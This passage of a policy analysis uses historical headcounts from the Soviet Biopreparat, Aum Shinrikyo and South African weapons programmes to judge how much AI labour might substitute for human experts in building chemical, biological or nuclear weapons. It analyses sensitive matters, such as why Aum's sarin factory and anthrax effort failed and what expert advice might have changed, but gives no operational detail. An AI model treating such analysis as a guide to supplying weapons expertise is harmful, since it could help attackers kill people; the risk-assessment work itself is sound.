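Alibek was in a good position to know how many people Biopreparat employed. He was its first deputy director for four years and said he was responsible for the 32,000 employees he counted. He gave Congress that figure in both 1998 and 1999. He is a less reliable source on the other ministries, because the Soviet Union told people little about secret work they did not run. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and picked up some of what they knew from military colleagues in relaxed moments. Alibek was an army colonel and may have known more than most, but his figures for the defence and agriculture ministries were probably estimates.

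He also had reasons to make the programme look formidable. Defectors are more valuable to their hosts if what they know is important, and Alibek built a second career on his knowledge. He was a programme manager at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, when he first testified, and chief scientist at the company Hadron the following year. In his 1999 testimony he urged the United States to put its resources into new, broader kinds of treatment for biological attacks. None of this shows that he inflated the payroll. He probably had more reason to exaggerate what the weapons could do, since that was likely to worry Congress more than the number of employees.

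Pasechnik's account is the most useful check because he defected three years before Alibek. According to FAS, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. That confirms the programme was very large, but it can't be converted into a headcount without the original estimate. That estimate may also have been poor, since Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged US intelligence on the Soviet programme meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s.

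President Boris Yeltsin also acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992, and that September Moscow announced that it had cut the programme's personnel costs by half. Smithson reports the percentage but not the number of staff, so the size of the cut can't be calculated. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the programme was purely defensive.

Figures for individual institutes provide another partial check on Alibek's total of 32,000. Tucker's article reports that Vector, Biopreparat's virology centre in Siberia, lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994, so it must have employed more than a tenth of that total. FAS says that Biopreparat had about forty facilities, a dozen of them major complexes. If the twelve averaged 2,000 people each and the other 28 averaged 300, the total would be 32,400. These averages are invented, but they show that Alibek's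 figure does not require implausibly large institutes.

The published totals agree mostly because they draw on Alibek, so they are not separate confirmations. Tucker relied on Alibek, and Smithson names Alibek's memoir as a principal source and also cites Tucker. FAS does not give a source for each of its estimates, but the top of its range for the network is the same 32,000.

The cuts after 1991 also give a rough idea of which staff the institutes valued most. Between 1990 and 1996, the centre for applied microbiology at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 per cent of its staff but only 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates. According to Tucker's article, some directors dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their best people. This suggests that they thought a small group had the expertise that was hardest to replace. But that group may not have been able to do the old work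 alone, because technicians also had sensitive knowledge, some of it about the weapons themselves.

### Figures for the programme

The figure of 9,000 excludes trained technicians, and none of the witnesses says how many there were. One technician for every scientist or engineer would bring the skilled total to 18,000, but that ratio is our own assumption.

FAS's figure of 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts, which would be about 11% to 22% of the 9,000 scientists, is the most interesting for comparison with a small AI workforce but also the least well supported. Grant records are consistent with a group of about this size. By early 1999, a Western-funded centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research was supporting 1,055 biologists, and about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated. But some of these people were surely not experts on deadly pathogens, and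 many experts may have been in neither group.

We calculated the person-years below by assuming that Biopreparat's staff grew steadily from zero in 1973 to the number shown in early 1992, about 18 years later. The result is probably too low, because it seems likely that the organisation reached its full size well before 1992.

| Who counts | People at the peak | Confidence | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
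| Everyone in the Soviet programme | 60,000 to 70,000 | Low: one main witness, who did not run most of the other parts | Not estimated, because the military part is much older |
| Everyone at Biopreparat | 30,000 to 40,000 | Moderate: the witness helped run it | 270,000 to 360,000 |
| Skilled staff at Biopreparat | 9,000 to 18,000 | Low: the upper figure assumes one technician per scientist | 81,000 to 162,000 |
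| Pathogen experts | 1,000 to 2,000 | Very low: no named source | 9,000 to 18,000 |

These totals include civilian and defensive work. If half of the skilled staff's time went into weapons, as FAS's even split would suggest, the weapons work took about 40,000 to 80,000 skilled person-years. None of the figures separates bench work from desk work, so they give no value for s, the share of the work that a computer could do.

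## Case interviews: Aum Shinrikyo's sarin effort

Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme was tiny compared with the other two. About 100 people built and ran its factory, which never produced any sarin. The sarin that killed people came from laboratories, where one chemist did most of the work with a few helpers.

Most of what outsiders know about these people comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a case study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing members in 2008, some of them on death row. The second edition, whose Japanese version is *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), added new interviews and corrected a mistake about the factory.

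The study lists 25 interviews with six people. Twenty were with either Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who made the sarin, or Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who helped him and treated the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the researchers could not record them. They never spoke to Hideo Murai, the physicist who directed the weapons work, because an attacker had stabbed him to death in April 1995. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, refused to see them. The accounts of Murai's and Endo's mistakes therefore come largely from former colleagues, who may have been glad to blame them.

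Trial records fill some of the gaps, but Danzig and his co-authors found that the Japanese police had concentrated on evidence for the sarin trials and paid less attention to how the organisation worked. An earlier source is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from seven months after the subway attack. It draws on Japanese officials, press reports and former members, and some of its figures were still provisional.

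### Who did the work

Hardly any of the cult's members worked on weapons, so its total membership does not measure the programme's labour. Most of the officials and experts interviewed by the Senate staff put worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, and the majority of members were in Russia. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* gives about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995.

According to the Senate staff, Murai's science ministry had over 300 members, including a number of skilled scientists. That figure still overstates how many people worked on sarin, because the ministry also ran the cult's other experiments. Murai's own projects included headgear meant to transmit Asahara's brain waves to his followers.

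Danzig and colleagues estimate that about 100 people built and ran the sarin factory. They do not say how many worked there at one time or how many were engineers. Two former members told the Senate staff that the cult had recruited working-class people specifically to help build its factories, so a large share of the 100 may have been labourers. Many probably did not know what the building was for. Bleek thinks ordinary members who staffed the weapons facilities often helped unknowingly.

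Six men formed the core of the cult's scientific leadership. Tsuchiya, the only chemist among them, had a master's degree in the subject. Murai had worked in a steel company's research department, and Nakagawa had practised medicine for about a year. Endo had trained in veterinary medicine and then studied viruses. The other two were Kiyohide Hayakawa, who had worked in construction, and Fumihiro Joyu, an engineer who had left Japan's space agency after a month. The Senate staff's list of well-qualified recruits seems to include a second chemist, but nothing connects that person to the sarin.

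In October 1993 Murai gave Tsuchiya four helpers: Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend, Murai's wife and a bodyguard. Murai chose them because he trusted them. Tsuchiya said he could not refuse them because they all ranked above him in the cult.

The sources disagree about who was in charge. The Senate staff assign chemical and biological research to Endo's health ministry, but also call Murai's ministry critical to producing sarin. This may be because, according to the interviews, Tsuchiya was formally Endo's subordinate but often took orders from Murai or Nakagawa.

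| Group | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cult members worldwide | 40,000 to 60,000 | Senate staff |
| Cult members in Japan | about 10,000 | Bleek |
| Science ministry | over 300 | Senate staff |
| Builders and operators of the sarin factory | about 100 | Danzig and colleagues |
| Inner circle who carried out the crimes in person | about 12 | Bleek |
| Leaders of the scientific work | 6 | Danzig and colleagues |
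| Chemist and assigned helpers | 5 | Danzig and colleagues |

These groups overlap because the leaders also carried out attacks, which would be strange in a state programme. In the subway attack, five men released the sarin and five others acted as drivers and lookouts. The five who released it were all science graduates of prestigious institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *A graphic warning from Japan* (2005). Their task can't have required much scientific training, but the cult gave its most secret work to the people it trusted most.

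### How long it took and what it cost

Murai asked Tsuchiya to look into chemical weapons in June 1993, saying that enemies might use them against the cult. Tsuchiya read about the subject in a university library and had made a small sample by July. The cult killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

We count from June 1993, although one could start in 1990, when Murai began work on a chemical weapons site. The cult dismantled the site that autumn, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and we found nothing in the sources to show that the later work built on this attempt.

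Danzig and his co-authors cite a United Nations estimate that the factory and its contents cost $30 million. They give no cost for the laboratory work, which must have been much cheaper. The cult could easily afford both, since the Japanese government put its assets at about $1 billion. Its labour was probably also very cheap, because full-time members gave up their possessions and lived in its communes, so an organisation that paid normal wages would have spent more.

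The laboratory used roughly six and a half person-years of work if Tsuchiya worked alone from June to September 1993 and all five people then worked full time until the end of 1994. About four of those person-years came before the Matsumoto attack. Both figures are probably too high for the sarin alone, because Nakagawa was also Asahara's doctor and Tsuchiya had orders to make about ten other substances, many of them drugs.

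If 100 people worked on the factory from August 1993 to December 1994, they put in about 140 person-years. If the staff instead grew steadily to 100 over that period, the total was about 70. Nobody has published what share of them were skilled. If a quarter were, as we assumed for the Manhattan Project's operating and research staff, the factory took 18 to 35 skilled person-years.

### Deaths and injuries

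Aum aimed the Matsumoto attack at three judges who were about to rule on a property dispute involving the cult. Danzig and his co-authors count eight dead and 200 injured. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives seven dead, with over 200 injured in one passage and over 500 in another. The eighth victim may have died after the Senate staff wrote their report. The judges survived, but according to the Senate staff, all three fell ill and the court had not released its decision more than a year later.

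Casualty counts for the Tokyo attack rose over time. Prosecutors at Asahara's trial began with 11 dead and 3,796 injured. The Senate staff gave 12 dead and 5,500 injured, and Danzig and his co-authors report later totals of 13 and 6,252. Amodei gives 14 deaths. The number of injured depends heavily on the definition of injury. The 6,252 are mainly people who sought compensation, and Danzig and his co-authors think that only a few hundred suffered serious physical injury, although some survivors still had problems with memory and movement more than seven years later.

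The cult also used VX, another nerve agent, against individuals it considered enemies. Danzig et al. and Bleek both describe these smaller attacks as consistent failures. That can't be quite right, because the study's chronology includes a fatal VX attack on a man in December 1994, and Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the attack as a murder.

The cult's chemical weapons killed a little over twenty people in all. Tucker writes in *Toxic Terror* that the subway attack "probably inflicted fewer fatalities than a conventional bombing would have". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing the Threat of WMD Terrorism* concludes that Aum was unable to carry out a true mass-casualty attack despite its money and scientific expertise. That is fair if "mass-casualty" means hundreds or thousands of deaths, but the subway attack was still a disaster for Tokyo, with a dozen deaths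 and thousands of people seeking treatment.

### The factory that made no sarin

When Tsuchiya had made only his first small sample, Murai told him to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin. Tsuchiya said he was reluctant, but the cult set up companies to buy equipment, and its members worked around the clock on a factory, which they declared complete in September 1993.

The cult's factory never produced any sarin. Only the first three of its five production stages worked properly, and the cult shut it down in December 1994. The first edition of the study reported that the factory had made a small amount, but further interviews convinced the researchers that all the sarin had been made in the laboratory. The largest amount Tsuchiya recalled making in the laboratory was 30 kilograms, less than a two-thousandth of the target.

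Nakagawa blamed Murai and Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who helped design the factory, for lacking the skills to manage such a large project. He thought they had tried to enlarge the laboratory process instead of adapting it for a factory. Haste led to poor workmanship, and a serious accident occurred in July 1994. Joyu tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with experience of such plants.

Nakagawa also believed the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He knew the people and the building well, but he was a doctor with no experience running a chemical plant, so his estimate is little more than an informed guess.

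Most of the programme's labour and money therefore went into a factory that contributed nothing to the killings. Using its 100 workers as the benchmark for the subway attack would overstate the labour many times over. They also cannot serve as a benchmark for producing sarin by the tonne, because they never managed it.

### The biological effort

Aum's biological programme began in 1990 and failed completely. Nakagawa recalled that the cult released what it believed was a deadly toxin 20 to 40 times that year. In 1993 the cult tried again with anthrax bacteria, releasing them from trucks perhaps 10 to 20 times. None of these attacks is known to have harmed anyone. Danzig and his co-authors estimate from members' recollections that the cult produced about 450 tonnes of liquid in its first attempt, so it clearly did not lack workers or equipment.

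Nobody has published a total for the programme's staff. Endo led it, and Kenichi Hirose, a physicist, was responsible for producing the toxin. Nakagawa, Murai and others helped, and Tsuchiya was occasionally assigned to the programme. The sources do not record how many ordinary members worked under them, or whether any had been trained to work with bacteria.

Danzig and his co-authors think the biological work depended much more on tacit knowledge than the chemical work did. They argue that a competent chemist could learn much of what he needed from publications, but a biologist working with an unfamiliar organism needed practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A microbiologist told his team that even a skilled colleague had needed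 six months in a leading laboratory to learn one technique that Endo may have tried. Chemists could also find out quickly whether they had succeeded, but the biological team never knew for certain what it had made.

This explanation is plausible, but the case is weak evidence for it because the two programmes also had very different leaders. Tsuchiya was a gifted chemist working in his own field, while Endo had studied viruses and was trying to grow bacteria. Danzig and his co-authors accept that this difference in skill affected the results, though they believe chemistry would have been easier for such a group anyway. Comparing only one chemist and one virologist cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the field rather than the leader.

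### Would better advice have changed the result?

Both sides of the debate over whether terrorists will use CBRN weapons have long cited Aum. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature, the doubters point to the difficulties the cult had. Writers on AI now cite the case too, because an AI model might supply the expertise that Aum lacked.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues most directly that the cult failed because it understood its weapons poorly, despite having plenty of money, and that technical assistance would have made them "many orders of magnitude more lethal". The paper's examples are the harmless strain of anthrax, the failure to find a useful source of the toxin, and the impure sarin in the subway.

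The interviews fit this account only in part. Nakagawa and Joyu said that the people involved knew they had a harmless vaccine strain but believed Endo could make it dangerous. A competent adviser might have told them that Endo was unlikely to succeed. But they had already ignored good evidence of failure. In 1990 Nakagawa tested the supposed toxin on mice and found no clear effect, and a member who fell into a tank of it did not become ill. A few years later the cult tried again to make the same toxin.

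The sarin in the subway was impure for a different reason. Tsuchiya had made much purer sarin before, but the cult destroyed its stock in January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of the chemical near its headquarters. In March, the leaders learned that a police raid was imminent and ordered a new batch. The attack took place two days later, and Tsuchiya did not have all the materials he needed. An adviser might have helped him improvise, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem, since the cult could have used its earlier sarin if it had not feared the police.

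In at least two cases, somebody in the cult gave sound advice and Murai rejected it. Late in 1993, Takizawa warned him that a truck they were preparing for an attack would catch fire. Murai told him to carry on, the truck caught fire, and one of the attackers was badly poisoned. In April 1994, Tsuchiya objected that the leaders had adopted an inferior production method. He said they reprimanded him severely, and he attributed his defeat to his low rank. Tsuchiya is the only source for the second story, and Nakagawa, who had proposed the other method, might tell it differently. Still, both stories suggest that an AI adviser would have made little difference unless Murai had been willing to listen.

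The interviews give more support to the opposing view, that haste, secrecy, bad management and lack of practice held the group back. Danzig and his co-authors describe leaders who set impossible targets and moved people between projects. Some leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Secrecy prevented them from hiring outside specialists, so they gave each job to the most suitable person they already trusted. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same study, likewise thinks the biological failure had as much to do with the cult's bungling as with the difficulty of the task.

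Advice might still have helped the cult a great deal. Secrecy harmed it partly by cutting the leaders off from people who knew more than they did. A model on a private computer could have answered their questions without exposing the secret, and it might have given them the second opinion on Endo's work that they struggled to get. The factory is probably the best example, because its designers lacked experience of production on that scale, and Joyu's attempt to recruit an engineer suggests that the leaders knew they needed help. But advice alone would not have fixed the bad workmanship, and it might not have given Endo the laboratory skills he lacked.

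The claim about "many orders of magnitude" goes well beyond this evidence. An increase of three orders of magnitude would mean 13,000 deaths in Tokyo instead of 13. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands of people could easily have died if the cult had not made mistakes with the sarin and its delivery. But they were judging what a better weapon might have done, not whether the cult would have built one with good advice. Danzig and his co-authors say only that the attack would have been deadlier with purer sarin or better delivery. At Matsumoto the cult used sarin about twice as potent and killed fewer people, although the two settings were too different for this comparison to be conclusive.

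### What the case can stand for

Aum is a benchmark for a small, well-funded group that can kill about a dozen people in one attack. The best headcount is the laboratory team of five, which included one trained chemist and did no more than about seven person-years of work. About ten more people carried out the subway attack, but they needed little time and no special training. These figures can't be scaled up to estimate the labour needed to kill more people. The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat were meant to give states weapons that could devastate cities, and nothing in Aum's record suggests that ten such teams could have produced weapons like that.

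The benchmark also depends on conditions that another group might not have. The Japanese police left the cult largely alone for years, even after its members had murdered a lawyer and his family. The James Martin Center considers groups like Aum too rare for Aum's experience to reliably indicate what others will do. A poorer or more closely watched group might need more people to get the same result, or might fail however many it had. But a better-managed group might have needed even fewer than five, since Murai chose the helpers for their loyalty.

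The interviews give some idea of how the work was divided between desk and laboratory. Tsuchiya spent a few weeks at most on library research, then much of the next year and a half at the bench. Planning and designing the factory would add desk work, but only to the part of the programme that failed. For the laboratory team, the share of work that could be done on a computer (s) was probably small.

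## Comparing programmes: why their sizes differed so much

Programmes with similar aims employed very different numbers of people, so past staffing doesn't show how much labour a weapon requires. South Africa is the clearest example. It secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1980s with no more than about 300 people, not counting those who enriched the uranium, while Los Alamos had 2,000 to 4,000 for roughly the same part of the work.

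### South Africa, Iraq and the United States

The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), which traced what became of the South African staff, estimates that the programme had about 70 people in the early 1980s and about 230 in 1989, when the government halted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, gives about 100 and 300. Both say that about half of the staff in 1989 worked directly on weapons. According to the Institute, only 40 of the 100 did so in the early 1980s, and only 20 built the devices. The others were mostly administrators and guards. Neither source explains the difference between the totals, but it is small compared with the gap between South Africa and Los Alamos.

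South Africa made seven devices with this staff. Robert Kelley, a nuclear weapons engineer, examined the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1993. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), he counts only five of the seven as weapons, because one was suitable only for an underground demonstration and another was never finished.

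The most useful comparison of biological weapons programmes is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which covers the Soviet and American programmes and the smaller efforts of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. The table's figures for biological programmes come from her book. She puts the Iraqi programme at about 100 people. We found no reliable headcount for the American biological programme or for Iraq's nuclear programme.

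| Programme | Staff | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, nuclear | 70 to 100 in the early 1980s, 230 to 300 in 1989 | About 20 years; 20 to 25 million rand a year by the end | Seven devices, including five weapons |
| Iraq, nuclear | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No weapon |
| United States, biological | No reliable figure | 27 years, about $700 million | Small arsenal using about six agents |
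| Iraq, biological | About 100 | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa, biological | No reliable figure | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |

Some of these results depend on the definition of success. Ouagrham-Gormley treats South Africa's biological programme as a failure. The political scientist Jacques Hymans questions this in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of her book. He points out that the programme's main task was to develop assassination weapons, and that death squads linked to the apartheid regime used them extensively. A small staff may therefore mean only that a government had limited aims.

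### Speed and prior knowledge

Most of the difference in headcount between Los Alamos and the South African programme comes from how fast they worked. The University of Pretoria estimates that an average of 70 people worked on the South African programme from 1971 to 1980, when its stated purpose was to develop explosives for mining and construction, and an average of 150 from 1980 to 1989. We calculate that these averages amount to about 2,000 person-years. If we instead use the Institute's figures for the 1980s and assume that the staff grew steadily from 100 to 300, the total is about 2,400.

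Los Alamos's peak staff was roughly 7 to 17 times as large as South Africa's, but we estimated that it used 2,500 to 5,000 person-years of labour, at most two and a half times as much as South Africa. Los Alamos did the work in about two and a half years, while South Africa took eighteen. The comparison is rough, because Los Alamos developed two types of bomb and South Africa completed only the simpler one, although it built more of them.

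South Africa also had the advantage of starting later. Its researchers knew that a bomb was possible, began by studying the published literature, and could use computers for calculations that people at Los Alamos had to do largely by hand. J. W. de Villiers, who is widely believed to have led the programme in the 1970s, told the Institute for Science and International Security that only three engineers had worked on the early design studies.

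South Africa needed far more labour than these advantages might suggest. Published knowledge may replace only a small part of the work, or South Africa may have used its staff badly. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since Kelley describes a programme that progressed intermittently for about 20 years without clear direction. We can't tell from a single comparison how much each factor contributed.

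### Output and bureaucratic growth

South Africa needed few people partly because it wanted few weapons. Officials told the Institute that they planned to reveal the weapons in a crisis, to frighten Western governments into coming to the country's aid. A handful was enough for that, and even at its peak the programme could make only one or two a year. By contrast, the Soviet biological programme kept whole factories ready for a major war.

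South Africa's desire for more weapons does not fully explain why its staff roughly tripled during the 1980s. In 1985 the government limited the programme to seven weapons, but the staff continued to grow. Some of this growth was for production, since South Africa completed most of the weapons after 1987. Armscor, the state arms company that had taken over the work, also began research on a more advanced design. An Armscor official told the Institute that this research helped to keep scientists and technicians interested in their jobs. The company spent 36 million rand, more than a year's running costs, on new laboratories and improvements to the old building, and started to diversify into conventional military products. The 1989 headcount therefore includes people whose work was not needed for the seven weapons.

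Rivalry between agencies also added labour. The Atomic Energy Board, a civilian agency, had started the programme, but Armscor considered the device it inherited from the Board to be below its standards. Armscor's own facility duplicated most of what the Board already had. Kelley writes that Armscor's engineers understood manufacturing and reliability but not physics. The Board's scientists had that knowledge, but the Institute reports that they became discouraged by their reduced role and began to leave.

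The two accounts differ sharply on how well this worked. The Institute credits the programme with "perseverance, patience, and technical competence", while Kelley blames "internal conflict, indifference and confusion" for its failure. According to Kelley, a safety defect left South Africa without a usable weapon from 1982 to 1988, when it was most likely to want one. The Institute says that Armscor completed its first fully approved weapon in August 1987, after long work on safety and reliability. They may be describing the same delay, which the Institute regards as careful engineering and Kelley as mismanagement.

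Differences in spending suggest that much of the Soviet biological effort was wasted too. Ouagrham-Gormley's book gives an estimated cost of $35 billion for the Soviet programme over sixty years, about fifty times the cost of the American programme. The Soviet Union made weapons from about a dozen agents, only twice as many as the United States. The comparison is crude, since the Soviet programme produced much larger quantities and the sums come from different decades, but it is hard to believe that the extra agents required fifty times the resources.

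### Secrecy and foreign suppliers

Secrecy can make a programme smaller while increasing the work each person has to do. South Africa gave clearance only to people born in the country who held no other citizenship, which must have limited recruitment. According to the Institute, secrecy also forced Armscor to make many parts itself, which was part of why refining the design took several years.

Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) argues that secrecy does most harm by preventing people from sharing what they know. The Arms Control Association's review of her later book of the same title reports that she contrasts the American programme before 1969, where scientists could exchange knowledge and be creative, with the Soviet programme after 1972, which divided its scientists into compartments. But the American programme also had management problems, which Lynn Eden's introduction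 to the reviews summarises as poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority.

The Manhattan Project was also secret, and it succeeded quickly, so secrecy alone can't explain why other programmes failed. The project had money and first call on scarce workers, which let it cope with problems that would have crippled a smaller effort.

Buying parts or skills from foreign suppliers also lowers a programme's headcount, because the suppliers' workers are not counted. In the 1950s and 1960s, South Africa sent nuclear staff to Europe and the United States for training. When sanctions followed in the 1970s, it set up secret purchasing networks but could not get everything it wanted. Enrichment plant staff had to solve at least one difficult engineering problem themselves because they could not buy a solution abroad.

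Headcounts can also miss labour supplied by a large domestic industry. Armscor had 26,248 employees in 1989, of whom only about 1 per cent were nuclear weapons staff. The University of Pretoria's count excludes indirect contributors elsewhere in Armscor and at the enrichment corporation. A group with no arms industry behind it would have to hire people to provide that help or do without it, so the figure of 230 to 300 is too low for such a group.

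### Programmes limited by material and programmes limited by skill

In nuclear programmes, producing the material usually takes longer than designing the weapon. In mid-1977, South Africa had a device that lacked only the enriched uranium, but its enrichment plant did not produce enough until the second half of 1979. Hiring more designers in 1977 could not have shortened that wait, and neither could an AI model that did only the designers' work.

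Iraq seems to have had the same problem in the 1990s. The Washington Institute's *Still Not Bomb-Proof* (1996) argued that Iraq might not be far from a bomb if it could get the material from abroad, even though inspectors had dismantled its known facilities. Bad management had also held Iraq back earlier. According to War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, neither Saddam Hussein nor Muammar Gaddafi understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of what was happening. The scientists did not always know what their leaders wanted, either. A programme with enough material may therefore still fail if it is badly managed.

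Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological programmes are different because their main difficulty is learning to use materials and equipment, not acquiring them. *AI and Cheap Weapons* starts from much the same distinction. It predicts that AI will matter most for weapons whose main cost is expertise, and less for nuclear weapons, because AI labour would not remove the cost of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

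N, the number of AI workers given by the formula, is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless we also know what was holding the programme back. A nuclear programme might need many AI workers for calculation and design, but supplying them all might bring the weapon only slightly closer. A biological programme might need only a few, and they could still matter a great deal if AI can provide the expertise the programme lacks.

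The Institute attributes the success of South Africa's enrichment plant mainly to its scientists and technicians, who spent years on trial and error. Some of that work was intellectual, and capable AI engineers might have shortened it, but they would still have needed people to build the plant and test their ideas in it.

### Why extra staff may not replace experience

Ouagrham-Gormley and *AI and Cheap Weapons* agree that expertise is the main obstacle to biological weapons, but they draw opposite conclusions about AI because they disagree about tacit knowledge.

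In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons. They held that designing the weapons takes both written information and judgement that designers pass on in person. If a generation stopped practising, they argued, its successors would lack some of the ability and have to reinvent it, so the world could in that sense partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

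Ouagrham-Gormley applies a similar argument to biological weapons. In her account, scientific papers and written procedures leave out much of what makes an experiment work, partly because scientists don't always realise which details matter. A team also has what she calls communal knowledge, which is spread across its members so that no one person has all of it. Hiring one expert from such a team, or obtaining all its documents, would give a new programme only part of the team's ability.

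Her evidence comes from interviews with former weapons scientists and from the history of the programmes. Philip Egert, who reviewed the book, highlights the delays and failures that followed when the United States and the Soviet Union moved work between sites or teams. He writes that Aum lost tacit knowledge in the same way when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. He also mentions a civilian influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The published article was eight pages long, too short to contain everything the team had learned.

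The delays after moves are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because the organisations still had their documents and much of their money. But moving also disrupts equipment, supplies and routines, so it would probably cause some delay even if tacit knowledge mattered little. The influenza study is weaker evidence because it shows only that the original work was slow, not how long a competent team would need to repeat it.

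If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, person-years are not interchangeable in the way the formula assumes. A team of 20 that has worked together for five years has done 100 person-years of work, but 100 newcomers with one year each would not have the same skills. South Africa's programme fits her view fairly well. About 400 people worked on it over its whole life, so we estimate they stayed five or six years on average, long enough to learn from one another.

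Hymans accepts much of her argument but thinks she does not define success clearly enough. The book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, but Hymans writes that a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk could have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Armies want weapons that are predictable and don't harm their own troops. Hymans worries that killing large numbers of people may be easier than meeting these requirements. If so, a less discriminating attacker would need less effort than went into military weapons.

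Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as the book describes. Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may also have helped, by giving its scientists room to avoid interference from Moscow. Iraqi scientists worked in a much smaller programme and could not hide from Saddam Hussein's circle. If Hymans is right, some of the Soviet staff who look redundant may have protected the people doing useful work. People working with an AI workforce would still need such protection, even if the AI workforce itself might not.

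### Could an AI acquire the skills?

An obvious objection to Ouagrham-Gormley is that an AI model might absorb tacit knowledge from its training data or work it out itself. Whether it could depends partly on the kind of knowledge. Egert explains that the book follows the sociologist Harry Collins in distinguishing skills that people could put into words but normally pass on in person from skills that are unconscious or too complex to describe.

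An AI might well learn skills that people can put into words, provided practitioners recorded enough of what they do in notes, videos or conversations and the model learned from them. The secret programmes' own records are mostly unavailable, so it would have to rely on civilian science. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ouagrham-Gormley's view that even a comprehensive understanding of civilian uses does not easily become expertise in weapons. If that is true of people, it is probably true to some extent of a model trained on their writing.

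The model would have to rediscover any skills that nobody can describe, or find a method that did not need them. Rediscovery takes a laboratory, time and results clear enough to learn from. Aum's biological team never knew for certain what it had made, so an adviser working from its reports would have had little reliable evidence. The adviser would also depend on the person at the bench to notice what had gone wrong and describe it accurately. A beginner may leave out an important detail that an expert in the room would have spotted.

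AI workers might have an advantage with communal knowledge. Copies of the same model start out knowing the same things and can share all their notes, which a compartmentalised human team can't do. But some of a team's knowledge is about its own equipment and its members' habits, and the copies would have to learn that in the laboratory, as new employees would.

Ouagrham-Gormley discussed AI in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. According to the university's summary, she thinks that AI and other new technologies don't overcome the barrier, because they require new expertise to deal with the problems they create. This has often been true of laboratory equipment, but it is less convincing for an AI system that can explain its own use and help with the problems that follow, provided its advice is good. Eden leaves the matter more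 open, asking which skills new gene-editing tools will still require and which they will make unnecessary. The same question applies to AI, and we can't answer it from the history of older programmes.

### The programmes we don't know about

All these comparisons rely on a small number of known programmes. The University of Pretoria lists nine countries known to have acquired nuclear weapons, and Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers only five biological programmes. Egert suggests that the book could have included a sect in Oregon whose members poisoned 751 people with salmonella in 1984. Nobody died, but the case would have added a very small group that carried out a biological attack.

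Programmes become known for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. South Africa revealed its weapons voluntarily, defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and investigators pursued Aum because it had killed people. Large programmes also employ more potential witnesses and leave more documents. But records can be lost even when a programme is acknowledged. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost most of the daily records of its visits to South Africa, and that a file clerk destroyed some of the surviving ones in 2009. Kelley had to reconstruct part of the history from memory.

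Failed attempts by small groups are the cases most likely to be missing from the record. Five people who tried to make a weapon and gave up after a year might leave no trace. Aum's laboratory team is known because it succeeded, so we can't infer from it how often a team of five would succeed. An attack that killed thousands could hardly go unnoticed, so any unknown attempts at one must have failed, stopped early or never led to an attack. Their absence from the record makes small groups look more capable of such attacks than they are.

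The direction of the bias is less clear for state programmes. A government could have built a few weapons with a small staff and never admitted it, as South Africa might have done if its politics had gone differently. If such cases exist, the known programmes make large staffs look more necessary than they are.

### Upper bound, lower bound or neither

If the headcount of a successful programme includes everyone who contributed, it is an upper bound on the labour needed for the same result under the same conditions. A group working under different conditions might need more people. South Africa succeeded with about 300, but it had its own uranium, an enrichment plant, a large arms industry and many years to do the work. A group without these advantages might fail even with 3,000 people.

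A headcount is not a lower bound on the staff a programme needs, either. South Africa employed far fewer than 2,000 people on its weapons at any one time, so the peak at Los Alamos was clearly not a minimum. South Africa could have managed with fewer still, because some of its staff duplicated other people's work or prepared for weapons that the government never ordered. Iraq's 100 people produced only ineffective biological weapons, but 50 better-managed people might have succeeded.

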